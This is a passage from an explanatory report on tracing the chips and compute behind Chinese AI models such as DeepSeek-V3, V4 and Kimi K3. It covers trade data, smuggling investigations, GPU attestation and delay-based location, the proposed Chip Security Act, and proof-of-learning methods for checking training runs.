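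At 2,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of V3's pre-training data. But they would equal a tenth of the examples in V3's fine-tuning set, where a small number of good answers can make a large difference. Generating that much text takes very little computing, so the computing a student model inherits is mainly what was used to train its teacher.

Evidence of copied weights is usually stronger, because anyone can download two open models, repeat the comparison and check it against many unrelated pairs. A near-perfect match is hard to explain without shared ancestry, although it does not show which model came first. The method requires both sets of weights, so outsiders could not use it to compare V3 with OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

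The account records are harder to assess because OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold them, compete with the companies they accuse and have not released enough for others to check the attribution. Even if every account belonged to the company Anthropic named, the records would show that it collected Claude's answers, not that it trained a particular model on them. Confirming the training would require the training data, which the accused developers have not published.

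## Tracing where the chips were and who used them

A model's weights can indicate what type of chip was used to train it, but not where that chip was or who controlled it. Investigators who get no help from the developer have to rely on trade statistics, contracts, inspections and leaks. Such evidence can support three claims: that restricted chips reached a country, that a particular company could use them, and that the company trained a particular model on them. An export official may need only the first two, but verifying a model's compute history also requires the third, which is the hardest to establish from outside.

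| Evidence | Strongest link it normally supports | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade statistics | Chips in a country | The final buyer and the type of chip |
| Inspections and smuggling cases | Chips in a country, sometimes in a company's hands | What the chips computed |
| Purchase and rental contracts | Chips in a company's hands | Whether the company used them, and for which model |
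| Officials' statements | Any of the three | The evidence behind the statement |

### Billing addresses and shipping addresses

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's models became famous, US officials began examining whether the company had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, a large share for a country its size. *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, cites Nvidia's regulatory filing, which states that most of this revenue came from goods shipped elsewhere and that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". The Star's *US probing whether DeepSeek got Nvidia AI chips through Singapore, other countries* (2025) explains that Nvidia counts revenue by the customer's billing address, so the 22% does not show where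 the chips went.

A criminal case in Singapore produced firmer evidence about some servers. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation. The minister K. Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers then went to Malaysia (Taipei Times, 2025). Local media connected the case to DeepSeek. Shanmugam did not, and described it as an independent inquiry that began with an anonymous tip (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia saw no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, according to The Standard's *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*.

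According to the minister, the servers were in Malaysia. To connect them to V3, an investigator would have to show that they reached DeepSeek before it finished the model in December 2024.

### The gap between Taiwan's exports and China's imports

Two customs offices can record the same server differently. Taiwan lists an export under the country it ships to, while China lists an import under the country where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese factory sells a $400,000 server to a Malaysian company, which sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

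| Shipment | Taiwan's record | China's record |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Malaysia | $400,000 export to Malaysia | None |
| Malaysia to China | None | $400,000 import of Taiwanese origin |

China's and Taiwan's records are both correct, yet China reports $400,000 of Taiwanese servers that Taiwan never reported sending there. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported in *No Red Flags*, a December SemiAnalysis article, that the value of servers China attributes to Taiwan is about 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. They presented the gap as evidence of smuggling and estimated that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power had ended up in China.

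Diverted chips can appear in official statistics because an importer who helps to break a US rule has not necessarily broken a Chinese one, and so has less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. But lawful goods that pass through a third country also widen the gap between import and export data. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the customs code also covers ordinary servers, which are not subject to the controls. The ratio of 75 is also a poor guide to volume, because it depends on how little Taiwan ships to China directly. If those direct exports fell by half, the ratio would roughly double even if no more servers reached China.

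The prices are better evidence of what was shipped. Dividing the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. That average fits a trade made up largely of eight-chip AI servers, since eight H100s at $30,000 each would cost $240,000 and eight Blackwell chips at $70,000 each would cost $560,000.

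It does not show which AI chips the servers contain, however, and some may be lawful. The United States has loosened its restrictions on the H200, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) links to a report that the US approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China. The approved chips may not have been delivered, but any approved servers that arrived through Southeast Asia would raise the average price just as smuggled ones would.

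The public figures also account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues put the trade they can see in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips per server, that comes to:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

A chip needs roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 220,000 chips would need 0.2 to 0.4 gigawatts, less than a third of the estimate. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. They also use private data, some of which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can repeat the customs comparison but cannot audit the total.

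Converting the total of 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips adds another uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gets 1.5 million by assuming one kilowatt per chip. At two kilowatts per chip, the number would be 750,000.

Even a correct national total would be little evidence about any particular model. According to Unemployment Labs's best estimates, the five training clusters behind the models that match Blackwell had between 6,600 and 9,250 chips altogether, or about 1% of SemiAnalysis's total of 750,000. Even if that total were ten times too high, there would be more than enough chips for all five.

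### Claims about DeepSeek's chips

Unlike the trade data, news reports and officials' statements name companies and sometimes models. According to Asia Times, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain chips including the H100. In December, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips.

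In February, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior Trump administration official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The model was presumably V4, which came out in April. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China.

This statement covers all three links, but the official was anonymous and would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticised US trade policy but did not address the claim.

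The weights of the V4 models now support one part of the official's account, since they match Blackwell chips. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" of American chips before releasing the model. If the November analysis is right, DeepSeek left at least one of them in place. The figure of "several thousand" chips also fits Unemployment Labs' rough estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 for the two V4 models together. The only published support for the location in Inner Mongolia is the official's word.

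### Claims about Moonshot's chips

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The accusation concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

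Kratsios stated the access as fact but said only that it was "likely" linked to training. He published no technical evidence for either claim. Four months later, Unemployment Labs found that K3's weights match a chip with 152 cores, which fits the GB300 and the similar GB200. Its calculation did not depend on the accusation but is consistent with it about the chip.

The most detailed evidence about Moonshot comes from financing documents that Bloomberg saw in November 2026. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the documents describe an August deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers were in Qingyang, in western China, and belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had bought them from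 a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them.

Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan to buy the servers and offered the bank the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The bank therefore had a reason to check that the servers existed, but a borrower can benefit from naming a famous customer. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot, which could mean that someone had corrected them or wanted to hide the deal. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they did not do business with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

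Suppose the documents are accurate. They would put restricted chips in China and in Moonshot's hands, but they would not explain how Moonshot trained K3:

- Moonshot released K3 in July, before the August deal.
- The B300 has 148 cores, whereas K3's weights match 152.
- At the usual eight chips per server, 32 servers hold 256 chips, about a quarter of the lowest estimate for K3's training cluster.

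Moonshot could have used the servers for later post-training, including that of Kimi K3.1-Pro, or simply to answer users' requests.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Governments can demand sales records and inspect a building, which analysts working from public data cannot do. The US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centres, used both powers. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the sequence:

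1. In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation.
2. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
3. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, a visit to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as declared.
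4. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement does not disclose what the agents found. It also announces no charges and does not give the number or value of the chips involved, as 黃 notes in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026). *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) reports that there were still no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

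House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed investigation, after a Commerce official told Reuters that in August 2025 the company had contacted employees working on it and asked for a meeting. Nvidia said that it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and the Commerce bureau that enforces the controls said that it acts "strictly by the book" (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Any influence would bear on the quality of the evidence, because investigators depend on the seller for many of the sales records.

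In late November, Haslam (2026) reported in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* that racks of Blackwell chips had turned up in a Chinese data centre with ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The report does not establish that Megaspeed supplied the chips, nor does it connect them to a model.

Court cases may eventually provide stronger evidence that chips reached China than an anonymous official's remark, because defendants can challenge the evidence in court. The US Department of Justice says prosecutors have accused seventeen defendants in six other investigations of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. But prosecutors have to prove an illegal export, not what the buyer computed afterwards, so even a conviction may provide no evidence about a model.

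### Training abroad on rented chips

A company can train on chips that it never imports. It can send its data and code to a data centre abroad, run the training there, and bring back the finished weights. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the files are small enough to carry by hand. At four bytes per token, its 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 59 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. Its 671 billion weights, at one byte each, fit on a single drive.

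AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, intending to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. This plan would not have required them to bring any chips into China.

The chips' location, their owner and the nationality of the company using them can all differ:

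| Arrangement | Location of the chips | Owner | Company that trains | Chinese import record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | China | Chinese developer | The same developer | Yes |
| Rental from a local reseller | China | Reseller | Chinese developer | Possibly |
| Rental abroad | Malaysia | Foreign data-centre company | Chinese developer | No |
| Overseas subsidiary | Thailand | Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Its parent company | No |
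| Chinese-owned data centre | United States | Chinese company | The same company, working remotely | No |

Most of these arrangements have come up in the disputes over Chinese models. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials worried in 2026 that Chinese companies had acquired Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The law on rental elsewhere is changing. EconoTimes reports that a US rule of November 2026 requires licences for much of the overseas capacity that Chinese companies could use.

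In the largest reported example, Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to use. Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. The 36,000 chips could do that work in 74 hours even if each were only as fast as an H800.

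The report links a company to chips in a known country, which trade statistics cannot do. It does not show which models ByteDance would train there, or how much of the capacity would serve users instead. None of the six models that match Blackwell comes from ByteDance. An inspector in Malaysia could count the chips, and a location check that times a chip's signals could confirm they had stayed there, but neither would reveal who was logged in or what they were running.

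A company can rent Blackwell chips abroad, so an investigator who found no import record could not conclude that a Blackwell match in a model's weights was wrong.

### Applying the evidence to DeepSeek-V3

Very little of this evidence is relevant to V3, partly because of the timing. SemiAnalysis dates the sharp rise in the price of servers from Southeast Asia to 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek trained V3, and the Blackwell claims concern later models.

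The allegations about H100s are closer in time, but a company can have H100s without using them for a particular run. It can train one model on H800s while using its H100s for experiments or for serving customers. V3's reported cluster would have taken up only a fifth of the H800s in SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate, so DeepSeek could have had thousands of smuggled H100s and still have trained V3 as it reported.

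The Star notes that DeepSeek could have legally bought H800s, the chips it named, in 2023. This makes the company's account more plausible, but showing that it bought them that way would require a purchase record. The Star also notes that Reuters could not determine whether DeepSeek had used other, controlled chips.

In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published a letter quoting Nvidia's internal records, one of which puts V3's full training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The quoted sentence also appears in the summary at the start of DeepSeek's own technical report. Nvidia's staff probably copied it from there, in which case the record doesn't independently confirm DeepSeek's figure.

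The same letter points to a better source, Nvidia's own records. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Nvidia's technical staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. If they worked on the V3 cluster itself, Nvidia may have dated support requests, error reports or performance measurements that identify the chips. Such records would link a type of chip to a particular training run, but the letter quotes none.

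## Having chips report their own identity and location

Smugglers can falsify invoices and customs records, but some chips can also supply evidence about themselves. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contains a secret key with which it can sign a report about its hardware and software, a process known as attestation. A verifier can also time the signed reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. In December 2026 the US Congress was considering a law that would require checks on where exported AI chips end up and would allow timed replies as one method.

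### How a GPU signs a report about itself

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and any change to the signed message makes the signature invalid.

On an Nvidia GPU, attestation works roughly like this:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia fixes a private key in the chip and issues a certificate, a signed document that links the matching public key to that chip.
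2. When the chip starts up, built-in security hardware checks the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip puts this number in a report together with measurements of its hardware and firmware, and signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and then the chain of certificates, which leads from the chip's own certificate up to Nvidia's master key.
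6. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for approved firmware, and accepts or rejects the chip.

Nvidia has built hardware for this into its GPUs since the Hopper generation, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). The procedure for a single Blackwell chip is the same as for a Hopper chip, as Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* explains. It produces a token, a short file in a standard format that lists claims about the chip for other software to read.

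The random number stops an owner from reusing an old report. Without it, a data centre in Malaysia could record a valid report in January, sell the chip in February, and send the same report in response to every later check.

An accepted report shows that a genuine chip was running known firmware when it produced the report, but not what the chip computed before. Suppose DeepSeek let an inspector collect reports from 2,048 of its chips today. Each chip has its own identity, so if Nvidia had recorded whether it sold each one as an H800 or an H100, the inspector could tell them apart, which is impossible from the weights of DeepSeek-V3. But the reports would show only that DeepSeek has those H800s now, not that it used them to train V3 in 2024. DeepSeek would also choose which chips to present, so 2,048 valid reports would not rule out its having many H100s that it didn't present.

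To support a claim about training, a developer would have to collect signed reports during the run and link them to records of the run.

### Limiting a chip's location by timing its replies

A valid signature does not show where a chip is. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides the technical methods for locating chips into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based methods. In asset-reported methods, the equipment reports its own position, while topology-based methods infer it from the surrounding network. Delay-based methods are harder to cheat because they depend on a physical limit.

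Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the chip is within 2,000 km.

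Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and an official suspects that it is really in Shenzhen, in southern China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore in a straight line, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. The table shows what different replies to a landmark in Singapore would imply about the chip's location.

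| Round trip | Limit through fibre | Limit at full light speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

The third column matters because radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light. A smuggler with a chain of radio links could in principle exceed the fibre limit, so a cautious verifier would use the larger distance. Even the fibre limit leaves little margin at 20 milliseconds, since a circle with a 2,000 km radius around Singapore excludes Shenzhen but just reaches the southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island province.

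The owner of a chip in Shenzhen can delay its replies, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make them arrive sooner. Putting a relay computer next to the Singapore landmark would not help. Without the chip's private key, the relay would have to send the random number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature. The chip could not prepare its answer in advance either, because the number is new each time.

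For the same reason, a slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and signing takes time. A verifier can subtract the shortest time in which that type of chip could produce a signature, but not delays that vary with traffic. A chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to answer because its connection is badly routed. The fibre limit would then be 3,000 km, which is far enough to include Shenzhen.

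More landmarks can settle such a case, because the chip has to be inside every landmark's circle. If a second landmark in Jakarta, Indonesia, got a reply from the same chip in 20 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 2,000 km of Jakarta by fibre. Hainan is about 2,700 km from Jakarta, so the second measurement would rule out Hainan and the whole Chinese mainland, which the first could not do. If the signal could travel at full light speed, the limit would be 3,000 km, and the verifier would need a faster reply or a closer landmark to rule out Hainan.

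Delay-based location is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it is in China. A landmark in Hong Kong could in theory get a very fast reply from a chip in Shenzhen, but a smuggler would delay that reply or disconnect the chip. The method can work as enforcement only if officials investigate slow or missing replies and honest data centres are close enough to landmarks to pass easily.

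### Tests on real chips

Developers of delay-based location have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Dorsey writes that the method can identify a chip's country without hardware changes. Dorsey argues for compulsory tracking and gives neither the number of chips tested nor the error rate, so the commentary is evidence that the method can work, but not that it would work reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips.

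Dorsey also notes that Nvidia already offers customers an optional location-monitoring service, so it is hard to argue that tracking is impossible. However, smugglers would try to defeat such a service, unlike the customers who choose to use it.

In June 2026 researchers published a way to identify a GPU without using Nvidia's keys. Their program measures how long each of the chip's cores takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. These times differ slightly from core to core, in a pattern characteristic of the individual chip. The pattern was very stable on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell graphics card for personal computers. Over six hours at full load, the median variation was 0.09 of a clock cycle, the basic time step of a processor.

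The shape of the pattern was enough to tell the Blackwell chips in the experiment apart with 100% accuracy. That result does not show how often two chips would look alike among the hundreds of thousands in commercial use.

Latency also reveals a chip's generation, because the generations arrange their memory differently. The B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and its cores divide into two groups of 74. Fetching data from the other piece takes about 30 extra clock cycles, or 15.5 billionths of a second. The two groups total 148 cores, the same number Unemployment Labs recovered from the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older V100 has no such division, while the H200 has a different two-way split.

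The researchers combined this measurement with delay-based location. Using 169 public measuring devices on the internet, they estimated the location of a server with a B200 to within 44 km of its stated data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. This is much more precise than identifying the country, but the result comes from one server, and some places lack dense networks of measuring devices.

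Unlike a signature, a latency pattern doesn't require the verifier to trust Nvidia. But the pattern isn't secret, so an owner with full control of the machine could probably record one chip's measurements and later present them as another's. A well-protected signing key would prevent this. The method may be most useful during inspections. An inspector could run the program on each chip, keep the results, and compare them with new ones on the next visit to see whether the owner had swapped any chips.

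### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require security checks on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven co-sponsors from both parties introduced it as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025. It had not become law by 8 December 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 and ordered it reported to the House, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Accounts conflict on how the committee voted. *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gives the result as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, in which nobody counts individual votes.

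Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House bill in June. *Tech* (2026), a July news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate bill would include the measure. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

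On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defence bill (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The tracking requirements are presumably a version of the Chip Security Act, although the wording may have changed since June. When the text was released, neither chamber had passed it and the space for the bill number was still blank (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

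### What the Act would require

The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". It need not involve any signal from the chip, because the text lists several alternatives.

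| Mechanism | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | Periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site | An owner with notice can prepare for the visit |
| Company attestations | A US-headquartered company or another approved body confirms that it can account for every chip | Depends on the company's honesty and control |
| Location by ping | The chip exchanges signals with a trusted landmark server | Needs a network connection and a secure key |
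| Other mechanisms | Any method that Commerce finds gives "significant confidence" | Depends on what Commerce accepts |

"Attestation" means something different in the Act than in Nvidia's documentation. In the Act, it is a company's statement that it has kept continuous control of its chips, and no chip needs to sign anything.

Earlier versions put more emphasis on location. An August 2025 version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export. The June 2026 text calls only for establishing whether the chip has gone somewhere illegal, which an audit can also do. It also ties the requirement to the Commerce Department's recommendations, whereas the version the committee approved in March called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

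The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive them if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and the text's other conditions for a waiver were met.

Commerce could record each covered chip's location and current user, and demand this information from sellers and other companies that handle the chips. It could also require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. These powers would help an investigator connect a chip to a company, but not to a model, and chips that a Chinese developer rented abroad could still pass every location check. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence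 bill addresses such rentals separately, by directing Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

If the defence bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines, the first requirements would be due by the end of 2027. The department would have until the end of 2028 to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and could then take up to two more years to impose them.

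Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to these deadlines and to the word "periodic" in the audit option. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections, because otherwise an owner can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The Act would allow Commerce to choose either unannounced visits or a fixed schedule.

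### Supporters and industry

Supporters mainly argue that the United States cannot enforce its export controls without knowing where chips go. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", as quoted in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The original 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* also included a possible benefit for chip sellers. If officials could detect smuggling more easily, the United States might loosen some controls and allow larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June 2026 text would require the Commerce Department to report on such changes but would not require it to make them.

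The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's staff had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia did not put the statement in writing or respond to requests for comment. Still, the company's optional location service and the H100 demonstrations make his account believable.

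The two positions are partly about different things. Nvidia may well be able to make a chip answer a landmark server, while the association can fairly say that nobody has tested such a system at scale against owners trying to defeat it. Under the Act, Commerce could respond by relying on audits and company statements, at least at first.

There is no good public estimate of what the Act would cost industry. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at $240,000 a year each. It also expects the duty to supply information to cost companies less than $214 million a year, but that figure excludes the security mechanisms themselves. Those are conditions attached to export licences, which do not count as mandates under the rules for such estimates.

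### Keys, manufacturers and chips already sold

Attestation and timed replies both depend on the private key staying secret. Someone who copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen could load it onto an ordinary computer next to the Singapore landmark. The computer would sign each challenge within a millisecond or so, making the chip appear to be nearby. Someone who has protected hardware in hand also has more ways to attack it than someone working over a network.

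Because each chip has its own key, an attacker who steals one key can imitate only that chip. A verifier may notice the theft if the same identity appears in two places, and Nvidia can then revoke the chip's certificate. Stealing Nvidia's master key would be far worse, because the thief could create valid certificates for chips that do not exist.

The verifier also has to trust Nvidia, which issues the certificates, writes the firmware and publishes the reference values. Outsiders have trouble checking this work because important components are proprietary and undocumented. Gu and colleagues had to infer how parts of the system operate from patents, open-source code and observed traffic between a computer and its GPU. They consider Nvidia's design a major step forward, but found that it does not always hide when and how data moves, even when it encrypts the data. Export officials would rely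 on a company that profits from selling the chips, while foreign buyers might worry that the same firmware could let the company or the US government interfere with their equipment.

Dorsey argues that timing protects privacy because a chip can prove roughly where it is without revealing any customer's data. That is true of the signal itself, but a central record of every exported chip's location and user would be more sensitive, since it would show competitors or foreign governments how much computing power each company has and where. Under the June text, Commerce is to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms, and to consider how its rules would work in countries with strict data laws.

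Chips already abroad are the hardest to bring into such a system. Hopper and Blackwell chips have the hardware to sign reports, so new software might be enough, but the owner would have to install it and keep the chip connected. Someone holding a smuggled chip has a strong reason to refuse. The June text would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that stayed in the same data centre would not automatically need a mechanism.

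## Recording a training run so that others can check it

A chip can sign a report about its own hardware, but the report does not show what the chip computed. To prove that a stated run produced a given model, a developer needs a record of the run that others can test, which researchers call a training transcript. It contains checkpoints from throughout the run, the training data in the order the model processed it, and the code and settings. A verifier can use these to repeat part of the run and check whether it produces the same weights.

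*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that developers had no way to prove that they had done the computing a model required. Researchers have since built several prototypes, but have tested them only on models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

### Repeating randomly chosen segments

Hengrui Jia and colleagues set out the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Training changes the weights in many small steps, each calculated from one batch of data. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and records which data it used in between. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from, then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the later one. The method relies on training being hard to run backwards, so someone who has only the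 finished weights should need a lot of computation to invent a series of checkpoints that leads to them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. Proof-of-learning was mainly a way to show who owns a model, so the likely forger was a thief. In Shavit's setting the likely forger is the developer, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide a violation. The scheme works roughly like this:

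1. During training, the firmware on each chip occasionally pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory, and records a hash of them. A hash is a short digest that fixes a file's contents without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps the full transcript and gives the verifier hashes of it.
3. An inspector reads the recorded hashes from a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript behind each one.
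4. The developer loads that transcript onto a neutral cluster with no outside connection. The cluster repeats some segments and reports only whether they match.

Shavit also suggested requiring developers to produce their starting weights from a short seed, using a known random number generator. Otherwise, a developer could present the second half of a long run as a complete short run that began from unusual weights.

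The developer has to commit to the transcript before anyone chooses the segments to check, or it could forge all the others. *SciCheck* (2026) enforces this order by using a random number to choose the segments, one that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

Suppose a developer has forged 5% of the segments and the verifier repeats 60 of them. Each choice has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine segment, so:

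chance of catching at least one forgery = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

| Share of segments forged | Chance that 60 replays catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

If DeepSeek had divided V3's pre-training into 1,000 segments, each would have covered 14.8 billion tokens and taken about 2,700 GPU-hours. Sixty replays would take 160,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the run, and cost $320,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. A neutral cluster as large as DeepSeek's own could finish them in a little over three days.

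The last row of the table is a problem for compute claims, because one forged segment can hide a lot of computation. A developer that trained for twice as long as it claimed could report the first 999 segments honestly and report the rest of the run as the last segment. Sixty random replays would probably miss that segment. The verifier should therefore also measure how far the weights move in each segment, which takes no training, and replay any segment in which they move unusually far.

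Shorter segments take less compute to replay but more storage. If V3's training run were divided into 10,000 segments, replaying 60 of them would take only 16,000 GPU-hours. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next) as well as the weights. At a total of about eight bytes per weight, each V3 checkpoint would take 5.4 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take 5.4 petabytes and 10,000 would take 54 petabytes.

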